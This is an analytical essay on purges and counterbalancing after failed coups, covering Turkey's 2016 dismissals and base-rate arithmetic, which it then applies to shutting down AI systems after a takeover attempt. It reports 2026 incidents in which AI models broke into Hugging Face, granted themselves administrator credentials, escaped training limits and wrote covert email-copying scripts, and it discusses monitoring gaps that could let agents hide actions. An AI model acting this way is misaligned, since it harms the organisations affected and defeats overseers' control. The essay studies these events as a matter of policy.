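Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models the choice in two steps. The dictator decides how hard to purge, and the officers then decide whether to strike at once or wait. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p*₂ the chance that it would succeed later if there were no purge. A purge of strength *c* takes time to work and reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The prize for winning is the same in both periods, so the officers wait as long as *p*₂/(1 + *c*) is at least as large as *p*₁. The harshest purge they will tolerate is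 therefore

*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

If a coup has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now and would have a 40 per cent chance later, *c* is 3, and the purge brings the later chance down to 10 per cent. The dictator can take away all the strength that the officers expected to regain, but no more. If their chances are better now than they will be later, they strike whether he purges or not. Dictators should therefore purge when their officers are weak, even though they most need protection from strong ones.

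Sudduth's data fit this prediction. Dictators who took power in a coup purged most in their first years, when another coup was least likely to remove them. Those who took power in other ways faced more danger at the start and purged least then. Dictators were also more likely to purge, and to remove higher-ranking officers, when the estimated risk of a successful coup fell below its usual level in their country.

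Sudduth suggests that a failed coup creates a similar opportunity by showing the incumbent's strength. If so, the size of the purge that follows depends partly on how much the incumbent can get away with, and a large number of dismissals is poor evidence of a large conspiracy.

### Diluting hidden opponents in Ethiopia

In December 1960 Ethiopia's Imperial Guard tried to overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie and failed. Woldense (2022), in *What Happens When Coups Fail?*, argues that a ruler's main difficulty after a failed coup is that he cannot identify his opponents. Using 34 years of appointments to middle and senior posts, Woldense found that the emperor responded by moving officials from the periphery of the regime to its centre. He never relied on these outsiders in this way before or afterwards.

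Adding loyal officials dilutes opponents without anyone having to find them. If three of a ministry's ten senior officials are secretly hostile, ten loyal newcomers reduce the hostile share from 30 to 15 per cent. The three also have to work among strangers, which makes it riskier to sound out colleagues about another coup attempt. But the hostile officials keep their posts and their knowledge, and the newcomers may be less competent or have ambitions of their own.

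Haile Selassie ruled for almost fourteen more years. By the end, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*, he had curbed parliament and the nobility and depended increasingly on his control of the military. In September 1974 a committee of soldiers, the Derg, overthrew him. One case cannot show whether dilution prevented a coup before then or nobody was planning one.

### Who lost their jobs in Turkey

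After the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, Turkey's government chose to purge the whole network it blamed, Fethullah Gülen's movement, which denies any part in the coup. The government had reason to fear people it had not yet caught. The plotters had controlled more than 8,000 soldiers, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), and the government counted more than 250 dead. Rodrik attributes the Sledgehammer forgeries to Gülen's followers, so the idea of a hidden network inside the state was not far-fetched.

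The first list of dismissals appeared on 27 July 2016, six days after the state of emergency began. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* (2026) puts the total at 134,000 or more. The center is an advocacy group that describes the Gülen movement sympathetically, but its figures are close to the official ones where the two can be compared. In July 2026 the education minister spoke of about 33,000 removals, mostly of teachers (Ayhan and Güven, *Ministar obrazovanja Turske*, 2026).

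| Institution | People removed |
|---|---|
| National police | 34,636 |
| Ministry of Education | 34,393 |
| Armed forces | 26,206, including 150 of 326 generals and admirals |
| Judges and prosecutors | 4,006 |

The police and the schools each lost more people than the armed forces, although soldiers had carried out the coup attempt. The purge also reached critics with no ties to Gülen, such as academics who had signed a peace petition. The true total may be considerably higher, because ministries dismissed people by separate decisions that the government has never added up.

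Many employees had no hearing and learned they had lost their jobs when they saw their names in the Official Gazette. Dismissal brought a permanent ban from public service. Many people also lost their passports, and some had 15 days to leave public housing. Officials marked the dismissed employees' names in the social security database with codes that warned private employers against hiring them.

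The authorities also opened criminal cases against many more people than the plotters. In July 2026 the justice minister said that they had opened proceedings against 720,338 people over alleged links to the movement and convicted 127,102 of them, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated more than 720,000, convicted 127,000 over alleged Gülen links* (2026). Since 83,404 cases were still open, about four in five completed cases had ended without a conviction. The trials over the coup itself had convicted 4,891 people.

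The government could reply that it dismissed people to prevent another attempt, and that members of a secret network are dangerous before they act. This is a fair reason to remove some people whom no court could convict, but it gives officials no obvious stopping point. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches nationwide FETÖ sweep, seeks 968 suspects* (2026) reports that ten years after the coup attempt, police were still looking for 968 suspects in an operation across all 81 provinces.

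Denunciations probably added to the number of people purged, since people had a reason to inform on anyone they held a grudge against or whose job they wanted. The Justice Ministry says it protected more than 1.5 million people from unfounded tip-offs, according to *Adalet Bakanlığı 10 yıllık FETÖ bilançosunu açıkladı* on Memurlar.net.

### The evidence of membership

Officials relied on signs of contact with the movement. These included activities that had been legal, such as having an account at Bank Asya, sending a child to a Gülen-linked school, belonging to certain unions, donating to affiliated charities and staying in one of the movement's student houses.

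The most important sign was ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The Turkish authorities say that the movement created it for secret communication, but anyone could once download it from Apple's and Google's app stores. The authorities identified about 100,000 users, some of whom had never even used the app. In December 2017 the Ankara chief prosecutor announced that other apps had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. Some of the owners had already spent months in jail.

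A Turkish court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organization, mainly because he had allegedly used the ByLock application. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found three violations in his case. The Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing that he knew of the organization's criminal aims and intended to serve them. They had withheld the server's raw data from him without explanation, so he could not test their reliability. They had also used his lawful membership of a union and an association as supporting evidence.

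The European Court of Human Rights called the problem systemic and had about 8,500 similar cases pending, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). Turkey's justice minister accused the Court of partiality. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling* objects that the judges disregarded evidence linking the app to Gülen's organization. But even strong evidence of that link would not show what each user knew and intended.

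The Court took up this distinction again in May 2026, in the case of Şaban Yasak, who had worked in the movement's educational network. It held that the Turkish courts had not shown how his earlier lawful activities proved that he knew of any terrorist aims. It found by eleven votes to six that Turkey had violated the ban on punishment without law, reversing a 2024 decision by a smaller panel of its judges, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by the ECBA, an association of criminal lawyers that had intervened in the case.

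By June 2026 the Court had found violations for 3,554 applicants in this line of cases, according to a lawyer quoted in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws* (2026). The Center's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 947 more cases over post-coup terrorism convictions* reports that the Court added another 947 on 29 September. That brings the total to 4,501.

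These judgments concern criminal convictions. A state may reasonably need less evidence to disarm an officer than to imprison him, so the dismissals raise a separate legal question. In June 2026 the Court asked Turkey to respond to a test case on that question, *Candar and Others*.

### The appeals commission

Under pressure from the Council of Europe, the government set up a commission in January 2017 to hear appeals. The president and two of his ministers chose five of its seven members. The commission began reviewing applications in December 2017, almost a year and a half after the first dismissals, and finished in January 2023. It accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or 14.1 per cent.

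That figure counts only the mistakes that a body appointed largely by the government was willing to admit, so it is not the share of dismissals that were mistaken. The commission also rejected appeals from many people whom prosecutors had never investigated or courts had acquitted. Some of these rejections may have been right, since someone who was never convicted may still have been disloyal. But if reviewers rely on the same bank account or union card that led to the dismissal, their agreement adds little evidence that the dismissal was correct.

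A survey by the Justice for Victims Platform suggests that little checking preceded the dismissals in Turkey. About 86 per cent of those affected said that they had lost their jobs without an investigation, before one was complete or without a chance to reply, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's purge victims face job discrimination, financial hardship a decade later*. The platform campaigns for these people and surveyed them online, so those with the worst experiences may have been more likely to answer. Their answers can still illustrate how wrongful dismissal harms people. Of the dismissed civil servants who took part, 79 per cent said that employers had turned them away after learning of their dismissal.

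### Whether the purge crippled the state

Turkey's armed forces lost 46 per cent of their generals and admirals in the purge. The air force was so short of pilots that a decree in August 2016 allowed former pilots to return to duty.

Yet on 24 August 2016, less than six weeks after the coup attempt, the army sent tanks into northern Syria against the Islamic State. It took the town of al-Bab the following February, after a slow battle in which dozens of Turkish soldiers died. It captured Afrin from Kurdish forces in 2018, and in 2020 its drones destroyed Syrian government tanks and air defences in Idlib.

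These operations show that the purge didn't cripple the forces, but they don't show that it did little harm. Turkey was fighting weaker opponents, and Syrian allies did much of the fighting on the ground. Drones could do some of the missing pilots' work, which would have been harder against a modern air force. We also can't know whether the army of 2015 would have taken al-Bab sooner. The harm also depends on which jobs the purged officers held, because an army can promote a colonel to general in a day but needs years to train a fighter pilot.

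The damage to the courts may have lasted longer. In an August 2026 ruling on the imprisonment of the businessman Osman Kavala, the European Court of Human Rights (2026) found structural weaknesses in the independence of Turkey's judiciary that made it easier for the executive to influence politically sensitive decisions. Removing 4,006 judges and prosecutors plausibly contributed to this, since those who remained had seen that they could be removed too. It cannot be the only cause, because Erdoğan's government had begun to weaken the courts before 2016.

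Civil ministries face no test as visible as a battle. Critics say the government replaced experienced staff with loyal ones. If they are right, the result would be many slightly worse decisions, which would be hard to trace to the purge.

### Broad and narrow tests

A purge that catches most conspirators can still remove mainly innocent people, as an invented example shows. A state has 500,000 employees, of whom 8,000 are conspirators. A broad test flags anyone with certain ties to the suspect group. It catches 90 per cent of the conspirators (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the innocent (its specificity). A narrow test requires evidence linking a person to the plot itself, such as messages or a reliable witness. It catches only 40 per cent of the conspirators but clears 99.9 per cent of the innocent.

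| Policy | Conspirators removed | Innocent people removed | Conspirators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test for everyone | 7,200 | 24,600 | 800 |
| Narrow test for everyone | 3,200 | 492 | 4,800 |
| Broad test for sensitive posts, narrow test elsewhere | 4,200 | 2,844 | 3,800 |
| Broad test, then independent review | 6,480 | 1,230 | 1,520 |

The broad test wrongly flags only one innocent person in twenty, but because there are 492,000 innocent people, more than three-quarters of those it removes are innocent. Nearly nine in ten of those removed by the narrow test are guilty, but it misses most of the conspirators.

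The broad test catches 4,000 more conspirators than the narrow one but also removes 24,108 more innocent people, about six for each extra conspirator. The broad test is therefore worth using only if leaving a conspirator in his post does more than six times as much harm as dismissing an innocent employee. The harm of a wrongful dismissal includes the suffering of the person and his family, the loss of his skills, and the resentment and fear of colleagues who see that loyalty did not protect him.

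The answer depends on the post. A conspirator who commands tanks near the capital could help to overthrow the government, but a geography teacher probably could not. The table's third policy assumes that 50,000 posts are sensitive and that 2,000 of the conspirators hold them. Using the broad test only in those posts leaves 200 conspirators in them, compared with 1,200 if the state uses the narrow test everywhere. This policy also removes about a ninth as many innocent people as using the broad test across the whole workforce. The dictators whom Bokobza and colleagues studied also concentrated on posts that gave a minister the means to act, though they were protecting themselves. By this reasoning, Turkey had a much stronger case for a broad test in its armoured brigades than in its schools.

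No real government knows how many conspirators there are. If the invented state had only 1,000, the broad test would still flag 25,850 people, of whom just 900 would be guilty. That is not much lower than the 31,800 it flags when there are 8,000 conspirators. A government that took the number of people flagged as the size of the conspiracy would think the conspiracy was enormous in either case. It could get a better estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of employees in sensitive posts, including people whom nobody suspects. The investigations would have to be reliable, because conspirators are so rare that even a few false findings would greatly inflate the estimate.

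Testing for membership in a movement is also a poor way to find plotters if most members knew nothing of the coup. The test could be right about nearly everyone's membership and still be wrong about most people's guilt. A bank account, a school and a union card may together be convincing evidence that someone belongs to the movement, but adding a fourth sign of membership would not bring investigators much closer to the plotters.

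### Suspension, transfer and review

The choice between the two tests is hardest when dismissal is the only response. A government can suspend people on weaker evidence, because a suspension is easier to reverse than a dismissal. It can take away an officer's weapons and passwords immediately but keep paying him while someone examines his case.

Under the table's last policy, the state suspends all 31,800 people whom the broad test flags, and a review then clears 95 per cent of the innocent and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the conspirators. The state dismisses twice as many conspirators as it would with the narrow test alone. It also dismisses 1,230 innocent people, instead of the 24,600 it would dismiss without the review. This result depends on reviewers having new evidence, because they will repeat the original mistakes if they only look again at the bank records.

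Suspension has its own drawbacks. In the example, more than 6 per cent of the workforce is absent for months, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If the absent include most of the air force's pilots, the country may be in more danger from its neighbours than from another coup. A government could let scarce specialists work under supervision, with a second person approving anything dangerous. It could also end each suspension on a set date unless investigators have produced evidence about that individual.

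Transfer is less drastic. An officer who moves from a tank brigade to a training college loses the means to attack the government but keeps his salary and his reputation. President Lukashenko of Belarus moved officials to other posts in 2020 after they failed to foresee mass protests, and Baturo and Olar argue that many long-lasting autocrats manage their subordinates in this way. Reshuffling people instead of dismissing them may have helped these rulers last, or they may have been lenient because they already felt secure. Transfer leaves a real conspirator with his contacts and a new grievance, so it suits people under slight suspicion better than people against whom there is strong evidence.

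Reviewers need to be independent of the officials who drew up the lists. They should hear each person, let them see the data against them, and restore their job and pay if the case fails. Reviewers can also improve the test as they go. If they find that nearly everyone flagged for a bank account was innocent, the government should stop using bank accounts and reopen earlier cases that relied on them. Turkey's commission started too late for its findings to limit most of the dismissals.

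After a failed AI takeover, a government would have to decide which AI systems to shut down. It might also suspect that people at the company that built the hostile system had knowingly helped it or ignored warnings. Ties to the project would be a very poor test of guilt, because everyone who had worked on the system would have them. The same engineers might also be the only people who could find its remaining copies, so dismissing them all could weaken the investigation, as the loss of pilots weakened Turkey's air force. It would be safer to stop them from changing or running models alone, let them help while outside engineers supervise, and dismiss only those against whom investigators find individual evidence.

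## Deciding which AI systems to shut down

A society that had stopped an AI takeover would have to decide which other AI systems to shut down. Turkey's purge showed that loose ties to coup plotters are poor evidence against a person, but an AI system is much more closely tied to its own copies than an officer is to his colleagues. Ties between different models are weaker and harder to measure.

### How far a shutdown could reach

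The narrowest shutdown stops one instance, a single running copy of a model with its own instructions, tools and task. An alarm or an unexplained action is enough to justify this, because it usually leaves no more than one job unfinished. It solves the problem only if the cause lay in that instance alone. For example, a user might have told the instance to seize power, or an attacker might have hidden commands in a document it read.

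A wider shutdown covers every copy of the model. All copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they have the same chance of producing any particular response to the same instructions and input. If only one copy has acted on a disposition, the others still share it, but they may have had different tasks or fewer opportunities to act. Investigators could look for the disposition by running a fresh copy in a simulation of the original situation, but after a serious attempt they should switch off the other copies first. This would immediately cut off every customer who relied on the model.

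Shutting down the model family would extend the shutdown to earlier and later versions, smaller models trained on the hostile model's output, and versions that customers have adapted. This makes sense if related models misbehave in tests, or if investigators trace the hostile disposition to something the family shares, such as a base model or a set of training tasks. But it could remove most of a developer's products, including the older versions that customers would otherwise fall back on.

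A developer may have reason to shut down everything it runs even if its other models don't share the hostile system's dispositions. A hostile system inside the developer's network could have altered other models' training data or disabled the software that monitors them. Signs of tampering would justify a full shutdown, and it might also be justified if the developer can't establish what the system accessed. A full shutdown would also stop tools that the developer's engineers need for the investigation.

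The broadest option is to shut down comparable systems everywhere. This would require evidence that systems from several developers had independently behaved in the same way, that a training method common to the industry had produced the hostile behaviour, or that the hostile system had recruited others. Hospitals, banks and government offices that depend on AI would have no substitute. The shutdown would also remove AI systems that defend against attacks, so a hostile copy on a hidden machine would face less resistance. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

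### What related models have in common

Traits can pass between related models in ways that nobody would notice by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. When the first model had harmful tendencies, the second acquired some of those too, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect was mostly absent when the two models started from different base models. A shared base model is therefore a better reason for suspicion than a shared developer, though a model with a different base can still learn bad behaviour from text that openly displays it.

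OpenAI's models provide less controlled evidence. In July 2026 two of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of the break-in. In a separate test, a third model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, created an administrator credential for itself. OpenAI found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the July incident. Shared training could explain why several models misbehaved, but so could similar tasks or weaknesses in the systems they ran on.

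Models from one developer can also behave very differently. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in and placed tempting security systems nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol targeted those systems in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra more carefully to respect restrictions, so the result may show that training can remove a bad disposition, but Astra may also have recognized the trap.

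Astra's good result did not carry over to its successor. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Investigators would therefore have to test each related model rather than clear a whole family because one member had passed.

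### An invented example

Let *p* be the chance that a system shares the hostile disposition, and *q* the chance that, if it does, it succeeds in a takeover before the review ends. Let *H* be the harm that a successful takeover would do and *C* the cost of keeping the system off during the review. If the only alternative is to leave it running, officials should shut it down when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

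Suppose *q* is 0.01, *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 5, with harm and cost in the same unit. A close relative with a *p* of 0.7 has an expected harm of 7, so officials should shut it down. A rival company's model with a *p* of 0.1 has an expected harm of 1, so they should leave it on. If *H* is 10,000 instead, the expected harms are 70 and 10, and officials should shut down both models. The decision about the rival's model therefore depends on an estimate of harm that nobody can check, and an official who wants a broad shutdown can justify it by choosing a large enough *H*.

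Officials can also restrict a system instead of switching it off, for example by cutting its internet access and requiring a person to approve its actions. Suppose this costs 1 and lowers *q* to 0.002. The table shows the cost of each measure plus the expected harm that remains.

| System and harm | Leave running | Restrict | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative, *H* = 1,000 | 7 | 2.4 | 5 |
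| Rival's model, *H* = 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Close relative, *H* = 10,000 | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| Rival's model, *H* = 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

With this third option, shutdown is the best choice only for the close relative, and only when the possible harm is high. At that level of harm, the best choice for the rival's model is to restrict it. These results depend on the restrictions working even against a system that is trying to defeat them.

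The calculation also treats each system separately. Switching off one model may cause little disruption because its users can move to another, but they have no alternative if ten are switched off at once. *C* therefore rises with each additional shutdown, which counts against stopping every comparable system unless the possible harm is enormous.

Passing a test can lower *p*, though often by less than people expect. Suppose a test exposes the disposition in half of the systems that have it and never flags a system that lacks it. If the close relative passes, *p* falls from 0.7 to about 0.54. At the lower level of harm, the threshold for shutdown is 0.5, so officials following the original rule would still shut it down. Passing a second, independent test would lower *p* to about 0.37, but repeating the first test might add nothing, because a system that recognized the test once would probably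 recognize it again.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped all ten runs. If each run had had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have done so.

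### The pauses of 2026

Nobody has shown that any of the AI incidents of 2026 was an attempted takeover. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI described its models' actions in July as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI stood to benefit from this explanation, but no one has produced evidence of a larger aim. The incidents are still useful here because they show what developers chose to stop.

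OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work, restarted what met its new requirements and prioritized safety research. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A second incident on 20 September, in which a research model broke the limits of its training environment, led to another pause.

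| What OpenAI stopped or held back | How long | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (August) | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Confirmation that the fixes worked, and further attempts to defeat them |
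| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

In these pauses, OpenAI decided what to stop mainly by what a run could do and how capable the model was, not by model family. In the terms of the example, it tried to reduce *q* without waiting to learn *p*, which is sensible when nobody yet knows why a model misbehaved. It kept its customer products running, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued too. OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public services would have prevented the July break-in.

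OpenAI did give up one model entirely, the one behind the September incident. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), that model will not resume training, and OpenAI planned a new training run with changes to improve alignment.

Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had broken into three organizations. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Similar behaviour at two developers is some evidence of an industry-wide cause. Finding the same fault in both companies' training would be much stronger evidence.

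Outsiders could not easily check the restart in October. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

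By November OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements slow releases. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient.

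### Whether a wider shutdown is possible

Even a single training run can be hard to stop. In September OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI said the failure caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

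OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. If someone has withdrawn permission, the software stops producing output, so the shutdown does not depend on the job's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if Control Room itself fails.

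The decision to intervene may take much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone uses Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

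OpenAI's Control Room covers research, but the company says it can already take its public services offline because they run on a more centralized system, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A developer could therefore probably shut down everything on machines it controls, if the hostile system had not taken over the controls. It could not shut down a stolen copy on somebody else's machine, or a model whose weights the public can download.

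Governments could try to control the chips instead. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorization. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to agree to build it into all advanced AI chips. Chips that lack it would keep running without authorization.

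Someone would also need the authority to order the shutdown. OpenAI chose to delay its Astra model in 2026, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June President Trump had signed an order for the federal government to vet AI models on national-security grounds, but the power to examine models before release may not extend to switching off those already running. Rep. Ted Lieu's office website describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. iDNES.cz's *Kalifornie žaluje OpenAI. Vývoj nových modelů podle ní ohrožuje veřejnost* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing of dangerous models. Lawsuits usually move too slowly for the first days of a crisis, so a government would probably have to rely on emergency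 powers. No single government could order a shutdown of comparable systems in every country.

### Pressure to restart

A developer bears much of the cost of a shutdown but only part of the harm from a takeover. In the example, shutting down the close relative prevents an expected harm of 7 at a cost of 5. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is 0.7, so it would be better off keeping the model running. Someone who is accountable for the harm to everyone else should therefore have a say in when the model restarts.

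The developer has to pay for engineering and computing power, and its products are delayed. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July break-in. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it. The company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing a delay. OpenAI's president called the model a "generational leap" at the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

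A developer that pauses alone may also lose customers to rivals that do not. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Pausing together would make developers less likely to lose customers but has legal risks. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development. A government could remove the antitrust risk by ordering the developers to pause.

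A quick restart can be reasonable, since some faults take only days to repair. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements, and another model broke its limits 23 days later. The August requirements had improved detection but did not ensure that a run would stop. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, whereas in September it received an alert within minutes.

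After a takeover attempt, officials could set the conditions for restarting AI systems before pressure to restart them builds, and have outside examiners confirm that the developer has met those conditions. They could restart restricted safety research first and leave systems with internet access until later. Each stage would give the examiners a chance to find a fault while the system could still do little damage.

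### Whether people heed warnings

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people might ignore a warning, such as a failed takeover attempt, or learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, a developer could respond to a disaster by asking for permission to build a more capable system as a defence. The page compares this with COVID-19, after which risky research on viruses largely continued even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause of the pandemic.

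*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the most easily alarmed people tend to raise each concern too early. Others rightly dismiss it at the time, then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient.

Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of this view. The website described the response to earlier warnings as a "collective shrug", but OpenAI paused work twice, abandoned a model in training and held back another. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The incidents led to a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. These responses came even though nobody had shown that a system was trying to take power.

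Other parts of the record support the sceptics. Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the July break-in. An agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI's plan to train a replacement for the September model also resembles a practice criticised on the website, in which developers retrain a misbehaving AI without finding out exactly what went wrong. However, OpenAI did investigate how its training might have contributed to the July incident.

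People still disagree about what an adequate response would be. Soares called the July break-in "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in an interview for *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). By that standard, developers ignored the warning, because they returned to training more capable models within weeks. If the break-in mainly exposed weak containment, better isolation, monitoring and stop systems were reasonable responses, although the September incident showed that the first round of repairs was not enough. If it revealed a disposition that becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, those measures may only have delayed the danger. After a real takeover attempt, the same disagreement would affect how many systems people were willing to leave running.

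## Setting security forces, or AI systems, to watch each other

A government that has survived a coup attempt still needs an army, but it cannot tell which officers would join the next attempt. Many governments respond by counterbalancing, which means maintaining a second armed force that can fight the army if it rebels. Proposals to have separate AI systems monitor one another rest on similar reasoning.

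Dictators do more counterbalancing, or setting up rivals to the army, after a failed coup. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in counterbalancing in countries that had failed coups with the change over the same period in countries that did not. Failed coups had a statistically significant but moderate effect. The proposed explanation is that an army may retaliate when a leader creates a rival to it, and leaders can take that risk more safely after a failed coup. This fits Sudduth's model of purges, in which officers tolerate more when a coup is unlikely to succeed. Kyzym's examples, Sierra Leone and Turkey, make the explanation plausible but do not test it.

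### Why some soldiers resist

The second force might be a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that this force has to report to the regime separately from the army. It also needs access to the places plotters would try to seize.

Such a force could make a coup fail in two ways. It could make the coup harder to coordinate, because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet, whereas generals in a single army can talk often without arousing suspicion. It could also give its own soldiers a reason to resist, because the new rulers would probably disband or demote the guard in case the ousted leader used it to retake power. The new rulers could promise to keep the guard, but its officers would have little reason to believe them.

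De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested both mechanisms with data on security forces and sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by obstructing coordination. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of the book that grew out of the article. The review adds that the army's strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to the success of coups, so it probably does not explain the result.

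The data cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and news stories. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, points out that many earlier studies looked at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power. Such studies cannot show whether counterbalancing kept those rulers in power, because they leave out the rulers who counterbalanced and fell.

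A simple calculation shows how the second mechanism works. Suppose a coup will succeed unless an officer's unit resists. Let *s* be the chance that resistance defeats the coup, and *k* the chance that he keeps his post if he stands aside. Keeping the post is worth 1 to him, losing it is worth 0, and fighting on the losing side costs him *L*. He should resist when

*s* − (1 − *s*)*L* > *k*.

If *s* is 0.6 and *L* is 1, resisting is worth 0.2, so an army captain with a 90 per cent chance of keeping his post under the new rulers will stand aside, while a guard officer with a 10 per cent chance will fight. If plotters have already captured the leader and *s* has fallen to 0.3, resisting is worth −0.4, and the guard officer will stand aside too.

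South Vietnam and the Dominican Republic illustrate the two outcomes. In November 1960, rebel officers in Saigon seized the radio stations, the army's headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace. That gave his aides time to call in two infantry divisions from outside the city, and the rebels surrendered. In April 1965, plotters in the Dominican Republic arrested the country's leader, Donald Reid Cabral. The National Police was supposed to counterbalance the army, but many of its members joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds.

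### The effect on the number of attempts

De Bruin found that leaders who counterbalanced faced no fewer coup attempts, even though a lower chance of success should discourage plotters. Creating a new force raised the chance of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin attributes this to resentment within the army. Like a purge, a new force can give officers less reason to leave things as they are, because it competes with them for money and standing.

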